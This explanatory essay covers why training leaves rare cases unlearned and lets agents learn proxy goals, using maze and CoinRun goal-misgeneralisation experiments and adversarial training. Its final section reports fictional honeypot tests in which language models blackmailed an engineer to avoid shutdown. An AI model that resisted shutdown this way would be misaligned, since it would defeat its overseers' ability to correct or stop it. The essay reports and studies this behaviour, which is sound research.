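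Developers of language models describe the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, with scaling laws. These are curves that relate the final loss of many training runs to their size, usually in the form

L = E + a/Nˢ + b/Dᵗ

where N is the number of adjustable weights in the network, D is the amount of text, and the other letters are constants that the developers estimate from the runs. E is called the irreducible loss. It estimates what would be left with an unlimited network and unlimited text. The other two terms are the residual loss. They shrink as N and D grow but never reach zero, and they shrink slowly. If t is 0.3, halving the last term takes about ten times as much text. At some point a further improvement costs more than it is worth, and the developers stop.

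Reinforcement learning on language models levels off in a different way. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time training models on maths problems with checkable answers. They found that the pass rate R, measured on held-out problems of the same kind, followed an S-shaped curve in the amount of computation C:

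R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is its ceiling, M is the amount of computation needed for half of the total gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. If B is 2, a run that has used ten times M has made 99 per cent of its total gain. For their best recipe and a model with 8 billion weights, the ceiling was 0.61. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run, continued the run to 100,000, and found that the later results closely followed the prediction.

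Each problem has a correct answer, so a perfect system would pass nearly all of them. Almost all of the missing 39 per cent is therefore residual loss, and more computation with the same recipe and model would not remove it. Other changes can reduce it. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger models, larger batches and longer reasoning also raised it. The ceiling depends on the model, data and method used, and is weak evidence of what is achievable in principle.

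Developers sometimes leave reward uncollected on purpose. When they fine-tune a model with reinforcement learning, they may subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' output probabilities. If the penalty has weight β, the best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability for y and r(y) is its reward. Suppose the starting model gives the intended response 1 per cent of the time, and only that response earns a reward, of 1. With β at 0.1, the best policy gives it 99.6 per cent of the time. With β at 0.5, the figure is only 7 per cent, however long training continues. The penalty has this effect equally in common and rare situations, because the balance between reward and penalty is struck separately in each one. It is not universal,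 though. Khatri and colleagues left it out, in line with several reports on large training runs.

Developers also stop training deliberately when performance on held-out data stops improving, since further training may only make the network memorise its examples. Stopping early can protect the intended behaviour, as it did for the transformers that learned ridge regression only because they had not fully minimised their training loss. It can also end training before the intended behaviour appears. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that developers tend to give up some performance for lower complexity after training too, when they prune a network or store its weights less precisely so that it fits on a phone or a robot.

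### Why rare cases stay unlearned

In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) imagines an AI tool that proves inequalities. It passes most of its benchmark, which is full of short template problems, but it is unreliable when two quantities are equal or a denominator is zero, because such cases were rare in the proofs it learned from.

This is hard to detect from the average loss. Suppose a kind of case makes up a fraction α of the training distribution, and the network's loss on it is g higher than necessary. These cases add only αg to the average. If α is 0.001 and g is 2, they add 0.002, the same as if the loss on every case were 0.002 higher.

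The same factor also weakens the pressure to improve on the rare cases. Training uses the gradient to move the weights in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest, and the rare cases contribute to that average in proportion to α. If training could compute the gradient exactly, rarity would only slow learning, and a kind of case a thousand times rarer would take roughly a thousand times as many steps to learn. But in practice, training estimates the gradient from a small batch of cases at each step, and the common cases in the batch add random variation to the estimate.

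Consider one direction in which the weights could move to improve the rare cases. Let h be the average push that a rare case gives in this direction, and let s be the typical random push from any other case. Over m cases, the average push from the rare ones is αh, while the noise in the average is about s/√m. The two are equal when

m = (s/αh)²

If s and h are the same size, m is 10,000 cases when α is 1 per cent and a million when α is 0.1 per cent, so making a case ten times rarer makes it a hundred times harder to detect. But the formula applies only when the common cases affect the same weights. If they have no effect in that direction, all the variation comes from the rare cases, and m is only about 1/α. A rare skill that uses its own part of the network is therefore much easier to learn than one that shares weights with common skills.

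In reinforcement learning, a common case can still provide no gradient. In the method of Khatri and colleagues, the model attempts each problem 16 times, and training strengthens the attempts that scored above the average for that problem. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, none is above average, so the problem provides no gradient. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time will fail all 16 attempts about 85 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent of the problems are this hard for the model, about one problem in 670 will be a hard one that provides a gradient, or about one every 14 batches of 48 problems.

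Similarly, a mouse with a firm habit of running to the corner fails the same way on every attempt when the cheese is elsewhere in the maze.

Khatri and colleagues also tried permanently removing any problem that the model had solved at least 90 per cent of the time, reasoning that easy problems usually stay easy. This raised the model's performance ceiling. In the mouse's training, such a filter would remove corner mazes once the mouse had mastered them, so the distinguishing mazes would make up a growing share of the rest. It would not help with mazes that the mouse always fails, because these provide no gradient however often they appear.

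### Gradient starvation

The common cases could in principle also teach the intended objective. But once a mouse has learned to look for the corner, the corner mazes may no longer teach it to look for cheese. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In the paper's simplified model, one feature appears in every example of a class and a second feature in only some of them. As the network learns the frequent feature, the gradient shrinks, so it learns the rarer one more slowly.

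The effect follows from the usual loss for classification. With two classes, the loss on an example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin by which the network favours the correct class. The strength with which that example changes the network is

1/(1 + eᵐ)

Under logistic loss, an example's weight in the gradient is 0.5 when the network is undecided but only 0.0067 when the margin is 5, whichever feature produced that margin. An example that the network already classifies correctly and confidently by a proxy therefore has almost no further influence on training, including on how well the network learns the intended feature.

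Suppose that a proxy and the intended feature agree on 99 per cent of the examples, and that the network has learned the proxy with a margin of 5. On the other 1 per cent it is confidently wrong, so each of those examples has a strength of 0.993. The total pressure to learn the intended feature is

0.99 × 0.0067 + 0.01 × 0.993 ≈ 0.017

compared with 0.5 at the start. The pressure has fallen to a thirtieth, and the distinguishing examples, though only 1 per cent of the data, now provide 60 per cent of what is left. Starvation cannot silence them, because the proxy gives the wrong answer there. If there are no distinguishing examples, the pressure is 0.0067 and keeps falling as the margin grows.

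*Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows the effect in a small network with 500 hidden units, which had to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift made the groups just separable by a straight line, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to some of the points. Longer training didn't restore the curve, and neither did a different optimiser or standard remedies such as weight decay and dropout.

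The paper also proves that starvation can persist at the optimum, so it isn't only a matter of slow learning. The proof covers networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of their weights. It assumes two classes, a penalty on large weights, and two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled. In that setting, strengthening the dominant feature weakens the fully trained network's response to the other one. As a remedy, the paper proposes penalising large outputs instead of large weights. This limits how confident the network can become from one feature alone, so the examples continue to provide gradient for the second. With this penalty, the network learned the curved boundary in the crescent task.

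Starvation favours whichever feature is stronger and quicker to learn. When that feature is the intended one, starvation helps by keeping the network from picking up weaker features that would only make it overfit.

### Memorised exceptions

A large network can fit every training example, including the rare ones, without learning the intended objective. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied image classifiers whose training data contained a cue that was right for a majority of images and wrong for a minority. When they made the networks larger than necessary to reach zero training error, the average error on new images fell, but the error on those where the cue was wrong could rise.

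Their explanation, which they worked out mathematically for linear models, is that such networks favour solutions that memorise fewer examples. Suppose the cue is wrong for 50 of 1,000 training images, while the intended feature is noisier and is wrong for 10 per cent of the images in both groups. A network that relies on the cue has to memorise 50 exceptions, and one that relies on the intended feature has to memorise 100. Both then have zero training error, but the network that uses the cue will get new minority images wrong, because the 50 answers it memorised apply only to those 50 images.

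Developers might respond by giving the minority examples more weight in the loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that this standard approach fails in large networks, whereas discarding part of the majority works. The example suggests that this is because extra weight doesn't change how many exceptions there are, and an example with zero loss has no influence at any weight. But if the developers keep only 50 majority images alongside the 50 minority ones, the cue still has 50 exceptions and the intended feature now has about 10. The drawback is that they lose 900 training images.

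These results are from 2020 and come from two image datasets and simulations, so the effects may differ in size in current models. They do show that a model can reach zero loss on a sample and still have a large residual loss on the rare part of the distribution the sample came from.

### The trade between loss and simplicity

In both starvation and memorisation, training settles on a solution that requires less learning. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a formula for this tendency in an idealised learner. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the theory to alignment.

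The idealised learner is Bayesian. Instead of adjusting a single network, it spreads probability over every possible setting of the weights, w. It begins with a prior φ(w), and after n samples it multiplies the probability of each setting by exp(−nℓ(w)), where ℓ(w) is the average loss of that setting on the samples. The resulting distribution is the posterior. The share of it in a region U of possible settings is proportional to

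Z(U) = ∫ exp(−nℓ(w)) φ(w) dw, taken over U

A region can have a large share because its best setting has a very low loss, or because it contains a great many settings that are nearly as good as its best one. If the best setting in U is u, then for large n

−log Z(U) ≈ nℓ(u) + λ(u) log n

The local learning coefficient λ(u) measures the complexity of the solution. After n samples, a setting keeps a substantial probability only if its loss is within about 1/n of the best in the region. Close to u, the volume of settings whose loss is within a small amount δ of the best shrinks roughly as δ to the power λ. Substituting 1/n for δ gives a volume of roughly n to the power −λ, and the negative logarithm of this volume is the term λ log n. A solution in a broad, flat basin, where many changes to the weights make little difference to the loss, has a low λ. In textbook models where every parameter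 has its own effect, λ is half the number of parameters.

Now compare a simple solution u, which pursues a proxy, with a more complex solution v, which pursues the intended objective and has a lower loss. Let Δℓ be the extra loss of u and Δλ the extra complexity of v. Subtracting the two expressions gives

log (share of u / share of v) ≈ Δλ log n − nΔℓ

The simple solution has the larger share as long as

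n / log n < Δλ / Δℓ

A Bayesian learner's penalty for higher loss grows in proportion to n, the number of training examples, while its penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of n. The learner will therefore concentrate on the simpler solution, despite its higher loss, until n is large enough for the difference in loss to outweigh the difference in complexity. After that, it always favors the more complex solution.

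Suppose Δλ is 50, about what a hundred additional parameters would contribute in a textbook model, and Δℓ is 0.01. The ratio Δλ/Δℓ is then 5,000, and the crossover comes at about 54,500 samples. At 10,000 samples, the odds favour the proxy by a factor of about e³⁶⁰. The switch is abrupt, and with one per cent more samples than the crossover, the odds already favour the intended objective by about 140 to 1.

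If the two solutions differ only on distinguishing cases, Δℓ equals αg, where α is the frequency of those cases and g is the loss gap on each. Making distinguishing cases ten times rarer reduces Δℓ to 0.001 and moves the crossover to about 670,000 samples. With g at 1, the training data at the crossover contains roughly 545 distinguishing cases in the first calculation and 670 in the second. The crossover therefore depends mainly on the absolute number of distinguishing cases. Diluting them with common cases raises the number required, but only slowly. If there are no distinguishing cases, Δℓ is zero and there is no crossover.

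Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues imagine that developers specify aligned behaviour in a constitution and thousands of pages of detail, so completely that no other behaviour has as low a loss. A specification that long is likely to leave room for much simpler shortcuts that comply with it on most inputs. Under the formula, training can then arrive at a shortcut, and perhaps stay there, even though the intended behaviour fits the data best.

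The worked figures need some caution. The formula holds for large n and drops smaller terms, including the effect of the prior, which can delay or remove a crossover. λ also depends on the data distribution, so making distinguishing cases rarer may change Δλ as well as Δℓ. Developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path through weight space and never compares the volumes of distant regions. Nobody has established which quantity in an ordinary training run corresponds to n.

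### Why a proxy is often the simpler solution

The formula disfavors the intended objective only if that objective is more complex than the alternative. Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to expect it to be more complex in systems that search for actions that score well on an internal goal.

A proxy can save computation. A system whose only goal is the intended outcome has to work out, each time it acts, which things in its surroundings lead to that outcome. If training builds a good proxy into its goal, the system can skip this work and spend the computation on planning. Human evolution, which selects for passing on genes, is an example. People want food, company and freedom from pain, which are easy to recognise and were linked to reproduction in the ancestral environment. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly reduces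 its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

A proxy saves computation only if it has a stable relationship to the intended outcome, but the relationship doesn't have to be perfect. A system with limited computation can score higher with the proxy if the better planning it allows gains more in common cases than the proxy loses in rare ones. Hubinger and colleagues expect the pressure towards proxies to be greater in complex environments, where there is more to work out and more proxies are available. A penalty on long computations might discourage systems from developing an internal search, but for the same reason it could favour proxies in the systems that do develop one.

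A proxy can also be shorter to describe. Since many unintended goals fit the training data, the simplest of them is likely to be simpler than the intended one. The difference is greatest when the intended goal refers to something the system can't observe. Early humans couldn't perceive DNA, so a brain that aimed at spreading it would have needed an inborn model of what DNA is, whereas food and pain come directly through the senses. The mouse's designers have an advantage because the cheese is visible in every maze. A language model can't observe "what the user would approve of after careful thought" nearly as directly.

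In their remaining argument, Hubinger and colleagues expect systems to become competent at pursuing proxies first, and to move to the intended objective only later, if at all. Gradient descent improves one part of a network given the current state of the others, so a component that is useful only in combination with many others tends to develop late. To pursue the proxies alone, a system needs only information about how its actions affect them, but to pursue the intended objective through the proxies, it also needs information about how the proxies affect that objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the argument informal, and it assumes that the system's computation divides neatly into such parts.

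### What trained networks do

Gradient descent would behave much like the Bayesian learner if the solutions it finds most often also had the largest share of the posterior. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, using a problem small enough to count the possibilities. Their networks had to learn a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 128 strings of seven bits. They trained each network on 64 of the strings until it made no errors on them, which left 2⁶⁴ rules that fitted the data.

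A learner that chose at random among those rules would do no better than chance on the other 64 strings. The networks did far better when the true rule was simple, because even before training they were much more likely to express simple rules. Across 1,000 training runs with ordinary starting weights, the rule they reached most often was typically simpler than the true one. Drawing the starting weights from a much wider range weakened this bias towards simplicity, and the networks then tended to learn overly complex rules and made more errors when the true rule was simple. A Bayesian calculation predicted the main trends in both cases.

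This result supports the use of Bayesian reasoning about gradient descent. It also shows why developers can't simply remove the bias towards simplicity, since networks need it to generalise. But all the rules in the experiment fitted the training data perfectly, so the experiment shows how training selects among solutions with equal training error, not whether it would settle on a simpler solution with a higher loss.

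In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing that. They extend the theory to reinforcement learning, with regret in place of loss, and prove a similar formula for an idealised learner. Their main assumption is that no sequence of events has a higher return than the best expected return from its starting position. This is true in a world without chance if the network can represent an optimal policy. They then trained networks on a simplified version of the mouse's task, an 11-by-11 grid with no inner walls. In their main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of the episodes and on a randomly chosen square in the rest.

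The mouse improved in three stages. It soon settled into moving up or left with equal probability, regardless of where anything was. After a long plateau, it switched to taking a shortest path to the corner, passing through the cheese if it could. After another plateau, it began to go straight to the cheese wherever it was. At each switch, regret fell sharply and the estimated learning coefficient rose. Across 25 networks, the coefficient averaged about 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, although the estimates varied considerably within the later stages.

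| Stage | What the mouse does | Average estimated complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Goes to the cheese | 329 |

Elliott and colleagues observe that in one run, stopping at about the 2,000th update would have produced a mouse that ignored much of the cheese, even though cheese-seeking was the only optimal policy on the training data. In their view, an early policy can be a different kind of solution from the final one, and it persists because it is simpler. The usual view is that an early policy is a rougher version of the final one, held back by too little computation or a flawed optimiser.

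The timing of the switches gives the theory mixed support. When the researchers raised the discount factor γ, which reduced the penalty for inefficient routes, the mouse took longer to leave the first stage. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 added about 750 updates, according to a formula they fitted to their runs. The theory predicts this delay, since a smaller difference in regret should postpone the crossover. But in the same formula, placing the cheese at random more often also delayed the switch from the first stage to the second, by about 70 updates for every ten percentage points, although the researchers had expected it to increase the incentive to switch. They also leave open how gradient descent relates to their idealised learner, and a rise in complexity at each switch doesn't prove that complexity delayed the switch.

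Transformers trained on the regression task with hidden lists of numbers also moved from a simpler rule to a more complex one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Carroll and others in which training first approached the general rule, which had the lower estimated learning coefficient, and later moved on to the more complex rule that works only for the training tasks. Stopping early gave the transformers the rule that works on new tasks, whereas it would have left the mouse heading for the corner.

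## How do rare cases and imperfect optimisation combine to allow a wrong goal?

If mazes with the cheese outside the corner are rare enough in training, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses little reward and can count as near-optimal. But the mouse loses most of its reward after training if the cheese is seldom in the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem about the size of both losses. They also study a remedy in which an adversary chooses the training mazes, and test it in three small environments.

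### Distinguishing levels

A level is one maze, with its walls and the starting positions of the mouse and the cheese. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy objective is also best for the intended one. In a C-distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return under the intended objective, so C measures how severe the failure can be.

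The words "at least one" make the definition broad. In these mazes, the episode ends when the mouse gets the cheese. If the cheese blocks the only route to the corner, no policy can reach the corner, so every policy, including standing still, does equally well on the proxy. The level counts as distinguishing, even though a mouse that headed for the corner would run into the cheese and lose no reward.

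A share α of training levels is C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, a larger share, β, is C-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is close to zero and β is close to one. For simplicity, the model leaves out levels where following the proxy loses some reward but never more than C.

### Why a proxy can count as near-optimal

Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best achievable. Theorem 1 is that if α is no larger than ε, at least one such near-optimal policy pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return there.

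The proof constructs such a policy. In every level, it does whatever is best for the proxy. Where several courses of action are equally good for the proxy in a distinguishing level, it takes one that loses more than C. It loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels, by definition, and it can lose at most 1 in any other level, because no return is above 1 or below 0. Its average shortfall in training is therefore

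(1 − α) × 0 + α × (average loss in distinguishing levels) ≤ α ≤ ε

which makes it near-optimal. In deployment, its average shortfall is

(1 − β) × 0 + β × (average loss in distinguishing levels) > βC

If α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training, which is half the allowed loss ε. In deployment it loses more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so its return there is below 0.28.

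This policy loses more than αC in training, so with these numbers, adding distinguishing levels stops it from being near-optimal once α reaches 2.5 per cent. But a mouse that ignores the cheese in only a fifth of the distinguishing levels loses at most α/5 on average, so it remains near-optimal at least until α reaches 10 per cent. If it ignores the cheese in the same fifth of the distinguishing levels in deployment, it loses more than 0.14 there.

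The theorem shows that such a policy is possible, but not that it is likely. Which near-optimal policy training finds still depends on inductive bias, so even designers who knew ε exactly couldn't use the theorem to predict what share of distinguishing levels a real training method needs to start working.

### Training against an adversary

As an alternative to maximising average return, Abdel Sadek and colleagues study minimax expected regret, a decision rule from a 1951 paper by Leonard Savage. For each policy, an adversary picks the distribution of levels on which that policy has the highest regret. The aim of training is to find the policy for which this maximum is lowest. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep moving it away from the corner until the mouse learns to follow the cheese.

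By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of the best on this new objective is also within ε of the best possible return on every distribution over the same levels. The mouse sees the whole maze, so some policy acts optimally in every level and has zero regret whatever the adversary does. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has a worst-case regret of at most ε. The adversary could have picked the deployment distribution, so regret in deployment is also at most ε.

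In the worked example, the shortfall in deployment would be at most 0.02 instead of more than 0.72. Neither α nor the proxy appears in the proof, so the designers don't have to know which wrong goal to worry about. If the adversary is imperfect and finds only distributions within η of the worst one, the cap rises to ε + η. Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best on every possible distribution must be within ε of the best on the minimax objective.

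The comparison somewhat favours the adversarial method, because ε is a much stronger requirement in Theorem 2. A policy can fail completely in 2 per cent of levels and still be within 0.02 of the best on average, but to be within 0.02 in the worst case, it can't lose more than 0.02 in any level. The proof is short because it assumes that training has already achieved this. Experiments would have to show whether real adversarial training comes close.

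The guarantee also weakens when the policy can't see everything relevant. Suppose two mazes look identical to the mouse, but the cheese is to the left in one and to the right in the other, and a wrong turn forfeits a reward of 1. The best the mouse can do against an adversary is to choose at random, for a regret of 0.5 in each maze. Its worst-case regret then stays at 0.5 even if it loses up to 0.5 in other mazes that it could have solved perfectly. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) explain in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that, during training, once the agent reaches the regret bound in all levels, the adversary selects only levels where regret can't fall further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think refining the rule along the lines Beukman and colleagues proposed could deal with this.

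An adversary that minimised return would be easier to build than one that maximised regret, since it would not require knowing the best possible return, but it could succeed by choosing unsolvable mazes. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried such adversaries in the corner mazes, under most settings about 80 per cent of the levels the adversaries stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary corner mazes. The mice trained this way performed badly even when the cheese was in the corner. Maximising regret avoids this problem because an unsolvable maze has zero regret.

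### The maze experiments

The three environments all use a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls. In each, the experimenters trained policies on a mix of a common kind of level and a rare kind, varying the share α of the rare kind from one in 100,000 to one in ten. They also tried shares of zero and one for comparison. They tested the policies on the rare kind alone.

| Environment | Common levels | Rare levels | Proxy objective | Share at which ordinary training worked |
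|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In Keys and Chests, the mouse needs a key to open each chest and is rewarded only for opening chests. Picking up every key makes sense when keys are scarce, but wastes time on detours when there are more keys than chests. Levels with scarce keys are only roughly non-distinguishing, and levels with extra keys only roughly distinguishing, because the best order for collecting keys and chests depends on the layout.

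Ordinary training, called domain randomisation, drew a fresh batch of levels from the fixed mixture for every update. When the share of rare levels was below the value in the table, the mice did well on the common levels and badly on the rare ones. But they scored highly on the rare levels when the experimenters counted visits to the corner or the dish instead of the cheese, so they were still competent. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a proxy goal even where that goal differs from the intended one.

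Training on many rare levels did not always prevent the wrong goal. Based on the batch size and length of training, an ordinary run in the corner mazes drew about 1.6 million levels. When 1 per cent of these were rare, the mouse trained on about 16,000 rare levels and still learned the wrong goal.

The experimenters compared this with two adversarial methods. Robust prioritised level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It samples new levels from the same mixture, estimates the policy's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest estimates. The policy trains only on levels from the store. The other method, ACCEL, also makes random edits to the stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. In the main experiments, no edit could turn a common kind of level into a rare one. But once a rare level was in the store, ACCEL could fill the store with variants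 of it.

In most cases, these methods increased the proportion of the policy's training levels that were rare, and worked at lower values of α than ordinary training did. In the corner mazes, every adversarial method worked at 1 per cent, and some worked below that. The best combination was ACCEL with exact regret, which the experimenters calculated with an algorithm that solved each maze. It was highly robust in all three environments at every positive value of α tested. At one in 100,000, it would have sampled only about 16 rare levels in a run on the corner mazes, so nearly all the other rare levels in its store must have been edited copies.

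Even so, each of the other methods failed below some share, although Theorem 2 holds for any α. The adversary in the theorem can pick any distribution at once, whereas a program that has to sample a rare level before using it cannot. The experimenters also tested one mouse per setting with the cheese in different positions in a fixed maze. With better methods and larger shares, the mice could find the cheese in more places, but some had blind spots where they still failed. A policy with a few blind spots can remain near-optimal at shares that would rule out a policy that always ignored the cheese.

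### Training longer

Further training should reduce ε, and with it the range of α in which Theorem 1 applies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in Cheese on a Dish, the environment where ordinary training was most robust. They extended ordinary training from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. At a share of 0.1 per cent, the mice gradually stopped going for the dish. At lower shares, extra training brought diminishing returns, and even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most adversarial methods achieved in 200 million. An adversarial run took about twice as long as an ordinary run with the same number of steps, so switching to adversarial training was a better use of computing time than making the ordinary run seven and a half times longer.

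Another test shows that the outcome depends heavily on inductive bias. The mouse sees the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the positions of one kind of thing. In the main experiments, six identical grids marked the dish and only one marked the cheese, which made the dish easier to learn as a cue. When only one grid marked the dish, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small values of α. Adding more dish grids made ordinary training much more likely to go wrong, while the adversarial methods performed about as well as before. The rewards and the shares of levels stayed the same throughout, so at a given α, the chance of a wrong goal also depends on how prominent the proxy is in the input.

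### CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs from left to right, past monsters and other obstacles, to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The training levels had different layouts and obstacles, but these differences did not help distinguish the goal of getting the coin from the goal of going right.

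The researchers then placed the coin at a random position in a small share of the training levels. With a share of 2 per cent, the agents were much better at going for the coin, and larger shares improved them further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe 2 per cent as enough to prevent goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, which is slightly stronger than the original claim. They also point out that the CoinRun researchers tested no shares between zero and 2 per cent, so a smaller one might have been enough.

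In the corner mazes, ordinary training still produced the wrong goal at 1 per cent and needed about 10 per cent to avoid it. This may be because an agent running right in CoinRun will sometimes hit a misplaced coin by accident and get the reward, whereas a mouse heading for the corner of a maze may rarely pass the cheese. Nobody has tested this explanation. The games also differ in graphics and level size, and the experiment with the dish shows that changing the input alone can move the threshold, so a designer can't assume that 2 or 10 per cent is a safe share for a new system.

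The range of positions matters as well as the share. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that, in a replication of CoinRun, agents trained with the coin spread evenly over the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere. Varying the position worked less well in the maze experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region at the top right and gradually enlarged the region. Performance on mazes with the cheese anywhere improved, but the agents continued to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the proxy was no longer perfect in training. This somewhat surprised the researchers, but it is less surprising given Theorem 1, since a proxy whose errors lose little reward in training is still near-optimal.

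Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a harder version, in which only a share α of the training mazes had the cheese in a region around the corner and the rest had it in the corner. Agents trained in the ordinary way did badly on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, whatever the size of the region. The adversarial methods increased the share of training mazes with the cheese in the region, and in some cases led to the intended behaviour.

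### Estimating regret

Adversarial training failed most clearly in Keys and Chests. ACCEL did worse than ordinary training there when it used a more realistic estimate of regret, which was the highest return the policy had ever achieved in a level minus its current average in that level. High returns are unlikely to occur by chance in a level with only three chests, so the estimate of what was possible was too low. If a mouse has never opened more than one chest in a level and still opens one every time, its estimated regret is zero, even if it could have opened three. Nothing in the estimate then favours keeping that level. ACCEL's flexibility appears to have made this worse by letting it follow the misleading estimates further.

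Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible policy, which is what training is meant to find. For each Keys and Chests level, the experimenters had to compare 21,600 possible orders of collection. Elliott and colleagues could calculate regret exactly in their simplified corner maze because it has only 14,520 possible states. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is intractable in complex environments, so practical methods use rough approximations.

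In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report that existing substitutes for regret fail to identify challenging levels, and that larger environments make the problem worse. They propose a new estimate and a level generator that gets more frequent feedback as it learns. Together these consistently outperformed existing methods, especially in larger environments. This improves the weakest part of the method, but the aim was to make agents generally more capable in new levels, and an agent can become more capable without acquiring the intended goal.

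*Dreaming in Code* uses a different criterion, learnability, which favours levels that the agent sometimes solves but has not mastered. This is a sensible way to choose training levels, but it could work badly once the agent has firmly learned a proxy goal. If a mouse never reaches cheese placed away from the corner, mazes with the cheese there would have a learnability of zero, the same as impossible mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied how methods of this kind affect goal misgeneralisation.

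Another option they mention is to use a value network, a part of the agent that predicts its future reward. But in CoinRun, the agent's value network, called the critic, predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. If designers had used this critic to estimate the best possible return, an agent that ran past the coin could have appeared to have little regret.

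The actor and the critic had learned different proxies. The actor's behaviour fits "go right", while the critic's predictions fit "get to the wall". When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall.

### Reaching and rewarding the rare levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues think it is often realistic to train on distinguishing levels before deployment, because developers can use simulators or environments that another model generates. The theorem covers any distribution over the levels the adversary can choose from, but doesn't cover other levels.

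In their experiments with a share of zero, level replay could not help because it never sampled a rare level. A version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese did prevent goal misgeneralisation, but its designers had supplied the variation that mattered by allowing those edits. They had to let the feature that would expose the proxy vary, though they did not have to guess the proxy itself.

The rewards in those levels also have to be correct, or an adversary could do harm. A reward function that mistakenly gives points for stepping on lava does no harm while no training map contains lava. An adversary that can add lava would find that a mouse that avoids it has very high regret, and training would then teach the mouse to step on it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect adversaries to improve as AI systems become more capable. That should make them better at finding rare levels, but also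 at finding mistakes in the reward function, so designers would have to get the rewards right in more situations they never thought about.

*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that first trained on levels of the game CoinRun with the coin at the end. The agent then continued to learn in levels with the coin elsewhere, without any information about reward there. The paper reports that the agent generalised to the correct goal. This method removes the need for correct rewards in the rare levels, but still requires access to those levels before deployment.

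## What do experiments on language models show?

If designers suspect that a mouse has learned to go to the corner rather than to the cheese, they can test it in a maze with the cheese somewhere else. Experiments on language models are cruder, because the models meet far more kinds of situation and nobody can calculate the best achievable score for an instruction such as "be honest". Researchers change the alignment training, the part of training meant to produce the intended behaviour, and count how often the model misbehaves in situations unlike those it trained on.

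The most common contrast is between chat and agentic use. In a chat, the model only writes replies to a person. In agentic use, it also calls tools (programs that let it read files, send emails or run code) and may take many steps before a person looks at the result.

### Safety training on chats, tests with tools

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that models from several developers sometimes took extreme actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In these tests, called honeypots, the model works as an agent with a strong goal and can advance it by unethical means. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the Claude 4 models failed these tests.

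They considered whether the safety training or the training for other skills had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in coverage. Nearly all of the safety training at the time consisted of chats without tool calls, and they think a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, the initial text-prediction stage. The pretraining text includes many stories about AIs that turn on people. In one honeypot, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often under its own name.

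Further reinforcement learning made the models in their experiments less misaligned, which is evidence that the training wasn't rewarding the bad behaviour. Some part of the original training may still have rewarded it.

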